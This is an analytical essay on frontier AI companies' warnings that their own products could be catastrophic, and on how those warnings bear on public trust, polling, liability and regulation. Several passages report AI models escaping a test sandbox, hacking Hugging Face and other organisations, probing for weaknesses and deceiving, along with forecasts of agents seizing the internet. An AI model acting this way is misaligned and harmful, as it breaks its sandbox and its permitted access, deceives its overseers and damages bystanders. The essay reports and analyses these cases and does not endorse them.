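# When makers warn that their own products may be catastrophic: effects on trust, liability and regulation

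## What a maker's warning is, and how AI companies came to issue them

Companies rarely tell the public that their products are dangerous. Cigarette makers denied for decades that smoking caused cancer, and most firms with hazardous products say as little about the danger as their lawyers and regulators allow. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are an exception. The heads of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have all signed a statement that treats human extinction from AI as a real risk, while their companies continue to build and sell AI.

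People disagree about why AI companies issue these warnings. Some think the warnings are sincere. Others think they are a bid for rules that would favor the companies already in the lead, or an unusually effective form of advertising. Whatever the intention, the warnings affect how much the public trusts these companies, what courts may hold against them, and what laws governments write.

A risk admission is a maker's public statement that its own product causes, or could cause, serious harm. A company that records a danger only in an internal memo knows about it but has not admitted it. The most important part of the definition is that the product is the maker's own, and the hard cases below depend on whether it is. Some admissions concern catastrophic risks, where there is a chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or worse. A catastrophic risk is existential when it threatens humanity's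 survival.

### Kinds of admission

Some admissions are voluntary, and others are required by law. No law required Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to publish a warning about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of them might be capable of taking over the entire internet. By contrast, a company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about dangers to the business, which securities lawyers call risk factors, as Anthropic does in its prospectus. The company still chooses the wording, but readers learn less about what it would have said voluntarily.

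Admissions also differ in whether the harm has happened yet. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Outsiders can investigate events like these and victims can give their own account, but neither is possible with a statement that AI might one day end humanity.

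The label on a pill bottle warns the person taking the pill, who can decide not to take it. Hugging Face, however, was a bystander, harmed by a test it did not run on a product it did not make. Extinction caused by AI would kill everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot, and a warning does not let them opt out. This is probably one reason AI executives take their warnings to governments more than to customers.

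Finally, a warning may come from the firm, an executive or an employee. Their statements can differ, so whether a company has admitted an extreme risk can depend on whose words count as its own. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded such statements company by company up to mid-2025. It found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews, that the company rarely discussed them in its official communications, and that the leaders of its parent, Google, did not discuss them. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out.

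### Hard cases

In the late 1880s Thomas Edison, whose companies sold direct current, campaigned against the alternating current that his rival George Westinghouse sold. His side used it to kill dogs and horses in front of audiences and promoted it for the electric chair. Much of what Edison said about the danger was true, but it was not a risk admission, because the product belonged to a competitor and fear of it helped sell his own.

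When a federal judge required American cigarette makers to publish notices on the harms of smoking, the notices fit the definition of a maker's warning because the companies were speaking about their own product. But the notices were compelled admissions, so they are almost worthless as evidence of what anyone at the companies believed.

AI executives mostly fall between these cases, because they tend to warn about AI in general. Amodei told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Because this warning doesn't mention Claude, a speaker could give it while thinking only of other companies' models. A workable test is whether the speaker exempts their own product, as Edison did. Amodei does not quite do so. In the September essay, he says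 that incidents similar to the Hugging Face one, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic too, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

Critics still read the essay as exempting Anthropic. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya as saying that the essay made the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power with Anthropic. If he is right, the warning partly resembles Edison's campaign. But the essay would still fit the definition, because a statement can admit a danger in the speaker's own product while also disparaging a rival's.

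A maker can also issue a warning while holding the product back, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026. These cases count too, because the maker is saying that wide release could do serious harm, even if few people can buy the product yet.

### Four questions that people run together

A warning raises four separate questions: whether it is true, whether the speaker believes it, why the speaker gives it, and what effect it has. Arguments about AI companies often confuse these questions, though answering one settles little about the others. Edison had a commercial motive for warning against alternating current, and he seems to have believed the warning. Overhead wires did kill people in New York, but alternating current still won out over direct current.

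Arguments in autumn 2026 often confused whether the people issuing warnings were sincere with whether they were right. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that AI developers sincerely fear their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this was no marketing stunt. His statement is testimony about their beliefs and motives, but sincere people can be wrong. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, separated these questions more clearly. They called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", yet thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, went further, telling the Security Council that the AI executives "are right".

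A warning's promotional effect is weak evidence of the speaker's motive, although sceptics infer one from the other. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that extinction warnings can double as a pitch for the technology's extraordinary power. Even if they do, a sincere warning would advertise that power just as well as a cynical one.

Each question needs its own kind of evidence. Surveys, verdicts and statutes show the effects of warnings. Private remarks and what people are willing to give up may show whether they believe their own warnings. Motive is harder to establish, since a person can have several at once. Technical research and, eventually, events can test a forecast about AI, but few of the warnings include a date. Amodei's gives 6 to 12 months from September 2026, which means between March and September 2027. But it claims that a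 swarm could be *capable* of seizing the internet, so the absence of such an attack in 2027 would not refute it.

### How rare admissions are

The best measurement so far is *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT FutureTech research group. It covers the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025, plus 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers collected every company's annual report, searched its website, and used AI agents to look for documents they had missed. In June 2026 they asked the companies for corrections, and 16 replied.

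This produced 539 documents. The team checked them against a list of 24 AI risks and counted an acknowledgement wherever a company recognised that a risk exists or is relevant, even if it described no response. A language model first went through the text, and a human reviewer then decided each company's result on each risk.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. The average top-100 company named about three of 24 risks. Companies in the top 100 most often named discrimination (41%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35%).

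In a companion survey, 272 experts rated how severe the harm from each risk was likely to be by 2030. Their ratings bore no clear relation to how often companies mentioned a risk. No company in the top 100 acknowledged that AI might concentrate power in the hands of those who control it, or that developers might race ahead at the expense of safety, though the experts rated both among the five most severe risks.

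Thirteen of the top 100 companies build general-purpose AI models, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of the thirteen (85%) acknowledged the risk of discrimination, while two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, which means AI systems acting against their designers' or users' goals or values. The gap is wide, even though the sample is so small that one more company would shift either percentage by about eight points. Misalignment is also the risk closest to what AI executives describe when they talk about losing control. Saeri and colleagues cite older research on corporate disclosure, which found that companies that choose what to report tend to report threats to their own finances and neglect risks to the public.

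In this study, a company can acknowledge an AI risk without admitting any danger in its own products. A bank that writes about criminals using AI for fraud, for example, has acknowledged a risk. So the share of large companies that admit a danger in what they themselves make or deploy is probably considerably lower than the 68% that acknowledged some risk.

The main gap in the study has the opposite effect. Because the study ranks companies by market value, it covers only listed ones and leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Saeri and colleagues also excluded model cards, the documents in which a developer describes the abilities and hazards of a single model, and any interviews and speeches that the company had not published as its official position. AI developers tend to be frankest in these sources. An interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind,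 expresses worry about deceptive AI would normally add nothing to Alphabet's score. The study is therefore a good guide to how large companies ordinarily behave, but a poor one to the few exceptions.

Even among AI developers, few issue such warnings. In the Future of Life Institute's record, only Anthropic warned of extreme risks regularly, both as a company and through its leaders. OpenAI did so sometimes. At Meta, Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, called worries about existential risk "complete B.S." Elon Musk had put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10–20%, but his company xAI published nothing on the subject. DeepSeek and its leaders did not discuss extreme risks, though their silence may not be good evidence of what they believe, since Beijing had reportedly told the company not to speak to the media without approval.

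### The record from 2015 to 2026

People who were not selling AI voiced this fear before any of these companies existed. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning within the decade.

Sam Altman was not strictly a maker either in the summer of 2015, when he ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds startups. In an on-stage interview at a conference held by Airbnb, he said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) records that remark and two others that people quote less often. Altman said that in President Obama's place he would commit perhaps $100 billion to research on AI safety, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. OpenAI did not exist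 until that December, so the remark was an investor's quip about an industry and reads as a maker's admission only in hindsight. It does show that Altman was talking this way before there was an OpenAI product to promote or a rival to hold back.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter was mostly not a case of the industry warning against itself, though people often cite it as one. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign. Musk did, and announced xAI a few months later. Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause had made little sense at the time, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying how they go wrong.

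The statement of May 2023 turned warnings about AI into warnings by its makers. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did several of their co-founders. The sentence gives no probability, proposes no measures and does not mention the signatories' own models. That vagueness presumably made it easier to sign, but it also means that the industry's best-known admission of risk commits its signatories to very little.

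The tone did not simply darken from there. Altman asked the US Senate for licensing of AI models in 2023, and by May 2025 was telling lawmakers that a requirement for government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The warnings of 2026 came after that lull, and the later ones followed actual incidents:

- 26 January: Amodei published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which named AI companies themselves as a tier of risk, after authoritarian governments; Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted the admission that this was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say.
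- July: employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that Reece (2026) excerpted, which said that society may need the option to buy time.
- 3 September: Altman gave an interview that Allen (2026), in *Axios interview*, called a "sobering siren".
- 7 September: OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI to be improving itself within a few years and thought nobody was prepared, in the paraphrase of Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*.
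- 8 September: Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and two senior researchers still at the company publicly agreed with the warning.
- 12 September: Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk endorsed the call the same day, as Berkowitz reported; Hassabis soon added that the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).
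- 23 September: Altman told the Security Council, at the session where Amodei also spoke, that "we could lose control of the future to AI".
- 14 October: Hassabis told a summit in Dublin that the year's hacking incidents were "early warning shots" and that bigger ones could come within a year or two if security did not catch up, as The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reported.

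## Whether admitting a danger makes people trust the maker

People can believe a maker's warning about its product without trusting the maker. When tobacco companies belatedly admitted that smoking kills, partly hoping to regain credibility, smokers could believe the admission and still distrust the companies. Conversely, a listener may find an AI executive honest and still think that talk of extinction is nonsense. Polls on public fear of AI therefore can't show whether the companies' candor has won them trust.

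Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), distinguished three reasons for trusting someone: ability (they can do the job), benevolence (they care what happens to you) and integrity (they keep to principles you accept, such as honesty). Admitting a risk might improve a company's reputation for honesty while damaging its reputation for ability and benevolence. An executive who says a product could kill everyone, and keeps building it, gives people grounds to doubt both the company's control of the product and its concern for them.

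### What the experiments found

Psychologists have long known that speakers are more persuasive when they seem to argue against their own interest. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). Participants read an argument from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal that prosecutors should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for less, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more.

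Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied the reasoning behind this effect in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). Students read a speech by a politician who wanted to stop a company from polluting a river. Some had learned that the politician had a business background or was speaking to a pro-business audience, so they expected the opposite message. Others expected the speech they got. The speech changed more minds when it was a surprise. A listener who can't explain a message by the speaker's background or a wish to please the audience tends to conclude that the facts must support it. On this account, the effect depends more on what the audience thinks the speaker's interests are than on what they really are.

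Lawyers sometimes reveal damaging facts about their own side before the opponent can, a tactic called stealing thunder. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested it in two experiments in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993). In the first, 257 students judged one of three versions of a criminal case, in which the prosecutor revealed damaging information about the defendant, the defense revealed it first, or nobody mentioned it. In the second, 148 students judged a civil negligence case. In both, the information did less damage when the side it hurt disclosed it first, and their analysis suggested that early disclosure worked by making that side more credible. But Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams found in *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (2003) that the benefit disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors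 that the disclosure was a tactic.

Advertisers make a milder admission when they say that a product has a flaw. Martin Eisend pooled the experiments on such advertisements in *Two-Sided Advertising* (2006) and found that these admissions made the advertiser more credible. They also improved attitudes toward the brand and raised intentions to buy, though the effects were modest on average. The effects depended on how much negative information the advertisement contained, how much the flaw mattered to buyers, and whether the disclosure seemed voluntary.

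Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope tested a much more serious harm in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (2013). Smokers saw an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes, with or without a warning about the diseases that smoking causes, and could then order some. The warning reduced orders when the cigarettes were due to arrive the next day. When delivery was months away, smokers who had seen the warning ordered more than those who had not. The researchers attributed the reversal to psychological distance, arguing that when a purchase is far off, people give less weight to details such as side effects and more to their general impression of the seller, and that a seller who gives warnings seems honest.

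In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Paul Slovic studied trust in the management of nuclear power, a technology that people associate with catastrophe. He asked 103 students to imagine 45 news items about how a plant near their homes was managed, and to rate how much each would raise or lower their trust. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it. The item that raised trust most was the creation of a local board with legal authority to shut the plant down. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), by Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon, qualified this result by showing that people interpret such news partly according to what they already think of the technology.

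### From minor flaws to catastrophe

These studies mostly measured how students or consumers immediately reacted to a single message, and none included a warning that a product might kill everyone hearing it. Whether their results apply to AI depends on how each effect works.

The effect of speaking against one's interest probably carries over to warnings of catastrophe, because it does not depend on the size of the danger. But it works only on listeners who think the warning harms the company. Those who believe that talk of extinction attracts investors, or leads to rules that hurt smaller competitors, will see a company serving its own interest. The experiments mainly showed that speaking against one's interest makes a speaker more persuasive, and participants who agreed with Walster's criminal about prosecutors did not necessarily think he was a good man.

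Stealing thunder fits the disclosure of an AI accident, which a victim or a journalist might otherwise reveal first. It doesn't fit a forecast that AI could end humanity, because no opponent is holding that back to reveal later. Critics who tell the public that the warnings are a marketing trick are doing what the opposing lawyer did in Dolnik, Case and Williams's experiment. If AI audiences behave like mock jurors, their criticism should cancel much of the benefit of warning.

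The research on advertising applies least well to warnings of catastrophe. Admitting a flaw in an ad works because the buyer can weigh it against the product's merits, as with a paint that comes in only four colors but lasts for twenty years. No merit of a chatbot compensates for extinction, and the harm would also fall on people who don't use the chatbot.

The delay effect is harder to judge for AI. Smokers in that study would receive both the product and the risk later, whereas AI users already have the product and the feared catastrophe, if it comes, is some way off. Still, people might think less about a distant danger over time but continue to see the company as honest. If so, trust in AI companies should have grown in the years after their leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

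Slovic's results suggest that a company would probably lose more trust from an accident than it could gain by being open about the accident. They also suggest that if people do come to trust the company, it is more likely because somebody else can stop it than because it was open.

### Ford's safety campaign of 1956

American carmakers had generally avoided reminding customers that people died in cars. In the autumn of 1955, Ford Motor Company's Ford division, under Robert McNamara, began to advertise its 1956 models on safety, under the name Lifeguard Design, and to explain how crashes injured people. Every car had stronger door latches and a steering wheel with a recessed center, meant to protect the driver's chest in a crash. Buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard.

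Chevrolet outsold Ford in 1956, and that year Ford turned its advertising back toward styling and performance. Henry Ford II, the company's president, is often said to have remarked that McNamara was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars. Detroit executives repeated for years afterward that safety didn't sell.

The sales figures are poor evidence for that conclusion. The whole American market shrank in 1956 after a record year, and Chevrolet had led Ford in 1955 too. By model year, Ford's output fell 3%, from about 1.45 million cars to 1.41 million, while Chevrolet's fell 8%, from about 1.70 million to 1.57 million, so Ford narrowed the gap. That doesn't prove that the campaign helped, since the two makers also differed in styling, engines and prices, and Ford had hoped to do better than narrow the gap. Ralph Nader argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) that customers had responded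 well to the safety equipment, and that pressure from General Motors, Chevrolet's owner, had more to do with the retreat.

Two features of the case limit what it can show about AI. Ford was selling a remedy along with the warning, so a worried customer could buy the belts. AI companies offer customers no equivalent, and Amodei's answer in September 2026 was for the whole industry to slow down. The dispute over Ford is also about sales, which are an imperfect measure of trust, because a buyer might have trusted Ford more and still preferred the look of a Chevrolet.

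### What Americans told pollsters

The AI companies' warnings have produced far more polling, mostly in the United States. Several pollsters have asked about the extreme claim that AI could destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cited a Yahoo News survey from the previous autumn, and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presented a poll for the magazine *The Argument*. Both polls predate the warnings of September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covered a mid-September poll by the London firm Public First for Politico, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of the month.

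| Dates | Poll | Subject of the question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Yahoo News/YouGov, 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely | SmarterArticles |
| 29 May to 3 June 2026 | *The Argument*, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely | Jain |
| 13 to 15 September 2026 | Politico/Public First, 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Express Tribune |
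| Released 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac, U.S. adults | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University |

The table's increase from 27% in June to 73% in September is weak evidence of a steep rise in fear, because the polls asked different questions and wording strongly affects the answers. The two polls from before September already differ by 26 points, more than any change that can confidently be attributed to the warnings. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably tell Politico that the risk is "moderate", tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned, and tell *The Argument* that extinction is not likely. The two highest answers in Politico's poll add up to 37%, compared with the 63% that news reports rounded to two-thirds. That poll was also probably taken when public attention was near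 its peak, since interviewing began the day after Amodei called for a slowdown and five days after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

Politico's poll also found that about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the statements were marketing, meant to make the products look more powerful or important. Landymore (2026) concluded in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying".

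Quinnipiac's respondents believed in the danger, but most did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% had a lot of trust in them and 21% had some, while 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all. If about 50% of adults think the leaders are sincere and 74% have little or no trust in them, the two groups add up to 124%, so at least about a quarter of adults must belong to both. This estimate is rough because it combines polls of different samples from different weeks. Even so, many Americans seem to think that these executives mean what they say about extinction and still not trust them.

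People can believe a company is sincere and still distrust it, because sincerity covers only the honesty part of trust. Americans had doubts about AI companies' intentions well before September. When CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults on 13 to 15 May, 78% thought the companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, and the same share thought the companies wanted to replace human workers. However, 71% also thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances. People who already think AI companies are seeking power can explain almost anything the companies say that way, including a request for regulation. This should weaken the effect that Eagly, Wood and Chaiken described.

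Many people are probably judging a type of person more than particular executives. In January, Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies' power, circulated a poll in which 26% viewed Altman favorably, 30% viewed him unfavorably, and 44% did not know or had no opinion. For Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who has been famous for much longer, the shares were about 34%, 49% and 18%. Since nearly half the public has no view of the best-known AI executive, a careful reading of his warnings is unlikely to explain why three-quarters distrust AI leaders as a group.

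Most people want outside control of AI developers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. When asked what American AI companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but that the public wanted to slow development rather than end it. Politico gave its respondents a simpler choice, and 48% said AI was already good enough and favored a pause, while 31% wanted to continue.

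Americans don't expect much from the government either. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quoted a Reuters/Ipsos poll on 7 October in which most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulations. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the most common answer to which party would handle AI better was that neither could do a good job (39%). Americans seem to want something for AI like the local board in Slovic's study, which had legal power to close the plant, but they have little faith in the people who would have to set it up.

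### Whether warnings or incidents moved opinion

In the same summer as the executives' warnings, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment in which developers test a system), hacked others and engaged in deception. In mid-September The Express Tribune carried a report that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main hack.

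This makes the September polls hard to interpret. Both the incidents and the loudest warnings came between the spring polls and these, so any change in opinion could reflect either. But answers to the few questions that pollsters repeated, or nearly repeated, changed rather little.

Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026), and was 53% in September. So the public became more pessimistic about AI before the Hugging Face incident and the autumn's warnings, and this measure changed little after them. Polls on the pace of AI show a similar pattern, though their methods and wording differ. In February 2026, 63% of the 5,119 adults in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) thought AI was advancing too quickly. In a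 poll of 9 to 11 May that YouGov (2026) cited, 71% said it was moving too fast. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on 24 to 28 September, after most of that month's warnings, and 64% thought AI was developing too quickly.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides better evidence on the period just before. It surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. Following the same people removes much of the noise from drawing new samples. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change well within the margin of error. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%.

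Opinion on AI can move quickly, and it moved over things people could see or expected to pay for. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 72% of those who opposed a local data center gave electricity costs as a reason. Concern about jobs is another likely cause. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a June Pew survey of 3,488 adults in which 71% expected fewer jobs over the next two decades. Warnings may still have contributed, since AI executives have been predicting job losses for years. But a forecast of unemployment is much closer to everyday experience than a forecast of extinction, and people can check it against what is happening to their friends and colleagues.

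The most direct comparison between a warning and an incident is a message test that Engagious, a research firm, ran in July and August 2026 with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show their moment-to-moment reactions as they listened to a script. On 28 and 29 July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic AI risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, were warning about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

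For the sessions on 13 and 20 August, the firm removed the three executives and told the story of Hugging Face in simple terms. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported "a sizable persuasive effect" and said the future dangers, which had sounded like fearmongering in July, now seemed plausible.

The test is suggestive, but it wasn't a true experiment, because Engagious did not assign people at random to hear one script or the other and changed other parts of the script between rounds. The August version, for instance, acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. The summary doesn't give the number of participants, their scores or the sponsor's name. The client was probably an organization that favors regulation, since the aim was to find a persuasive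 case for safety rules and the summary calls the optimistic script the "opposition". Such a client would have wanted to know what works, but would have had little reason to publish a disappointing result.

The result fits the rest of the evidence. Conservatives who heard that three rich executives were worried had to take their word for it, and Slovic's students also found bad events more informative than reassuring conduct. However, the Hugging Face story was also partly a risk admission, because OpenAI had disclosed what its models did. The August script replaced one kind of admission, a forecast, with another, the disclosure of an actual event. If the test is right, a company that wants the public to take AI's dangers seriously would do better to publish its accidents in detail than to repeat its forecasts.

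A maker that admits a danger would not necessarily gain trust. In both rounds, participants were reacting to the danger and the proposed rules, and the August script presented regulation as necessary because the companies were not taking safety seriously.

### Little trust, growing use

The years of warnings have not visibly raised trust in AI companies, as one would expect from the delay effect. It is less clear that trust has fallen. Pew found in both 2024 and February 2026 that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that a broader measure, confidence in AI to act in the public interest, was 46% in August 2026 and had barely changed since late 2024.

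These totals stayed flat while Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the companies rose from 59% to 65%, while among Republicans it fell from 60% to 53%. In the Rutgers survey, confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The warnings reached people in both parties, so they can't easily explain why trust fell in one and rose in the other. Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 is a more likely cause, since his administration made AI development a priority and he has dismissed talk of existential risk. Party loyalty seems to have affected trust in AI more than the companies' warnings did.

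Other measures did get worse. The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who said that the people and organizations leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% in April 2025 to 47% in March 2026, while the share who felt represented stayed at 5%. Most of the change came from people who had earlier said they did not know enough to answer, so it looks more like people forming a negative first opinion than losing trust. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI became less favorable in 2026 after improving for two years, especially among young adults.

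Meanwhile, people were using AI more. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026 in Pew's surveys, although Pew changed the wording of the question in between. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, and the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. Only 21% of respondents in the 2026 poll thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, about the same as a year earlier.

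The Annenberg panel is an exception. Between the winter and summer of 2026, the share of panel members who had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. Changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance in samples of this size, though summer holidays might explain part of them. It is too early to know whether the growth of AI use paused more widely or only in this panel.

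Many people who use AI also worry about it. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI. In the Yahoo News poll, where a majority thought AI would probably destroy humanity, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. When YouGov (2026) polled Americans in February, 63% had used AI and 58% had little or no trust in it, so at least a fifth must have been in both groups.

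People's continued use of AI products is weak evidence that they disbelieve the warnings. Someone who gives up ChatGPT loses a useful tool and is no safer from extinction, so they can sensibly keep using it, distrust its maker, and ask the government to step in. Jain's poll gives some support to the view that people don't really believe the warnings, because 25% of voters thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction and still did not put it among their two most important issues.

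## How a warning changes legal liability, with tobacco as the test case

Many people who use AI tell pollsters they think it is dangerous. This can matter in an American court, because someone who uses a product knowing its dangers may lose some or all of the compensation they could otherwise claim. A warning can therefore reduce what the maker owes. But an injured person's lawyer can also read the warning to the jury as evidence that the maker knew about the danger.

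Cigarettes are the best test of which effect is stronger. Smokers have been suing American cigarette makers since 1954. The companies denied the danger for about 45 years before the largest of them admitted it. The lawsuits made millions of pages of internal documents public, so anyone can compare what the companies said with what they knew.

### How a warning protects the maker

State courts developed most American product law case by case, and the rules still vary between states. Many judges rely on the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, sets out what it thinks the rules are or should be. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law textbook, reprints part of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under section 2(c), a product is defective if reasonable warnings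 or instructions could have reduced or avoided its "foreseeable risks of harm" and leaving them out made the product "not reasonably safe". An adequate warning meets this requirement. Makers usually need not warn about obvious dangers, such as a knife's sharpness.

Someone who sues for failure to warn must also prove that the missing warning caused the injury. If a smoker would have ignored a warning, the claim fails.

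A warning also supports a defense called assumption of risk. According to Daynard and Gottlieb, in *Casting blame on the tobacco victim*, this defense requires that the user understood the risk, freely chose to face it, and was willing to accept it. Traditionally, such a user recovered nothing. Most states now treat this as shared fault, so the jury assigns each side a percentage of the responsibility and the court reduces the damages by the user's share.

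A vague warning protects the maker less than a precise one, because courts often require proof that the user knew the particular danger that hurt them. Daynard and Gottlieb, who supported lawsuits against the tobacco industry, pointed out that a smoker might know that smoking is unhealthy without knowing how likely lung cancer is or how hard it is to quit. Addiction also weakens the argument that the smoker chose freely.

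Congress can give a maker stronger protection by prescribing the wording of a label and forbidding states to require anything more. Such a law can override, or preempt, a state-law claim that the maker should have warned more clearly. This defense applies regardless of what the injured person knew. It requires a federal rule, so a company that warns voluntarily doesn't get it.

### How a warning can be used against the maker

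Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. The Federal Rules of Evidence exempt an opposing party's own statements, including those its employees made about their work while employed there. An injured person can therefore use a company's web page, its chief executive's interviews and its scientists' emails against it. The company can dispute or explain these statements, but it can't have them excluded as hearsay. Sometimes the company will also want the jury to see them, as evidence that customers knew about the danger.

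A maker's public warnings about its product are useful to injured people because both failure-to-warn and design claims depend on whether the maker could have foreseen the risk. A company that has publicly predicted a type of accident will struggle to argue that nobody could have expected it. But a statement that a cigarette company published in 2000 is weak evidence of what it knew in 1960, so the many smokers who were already addicted by then and later sued needed older documents.

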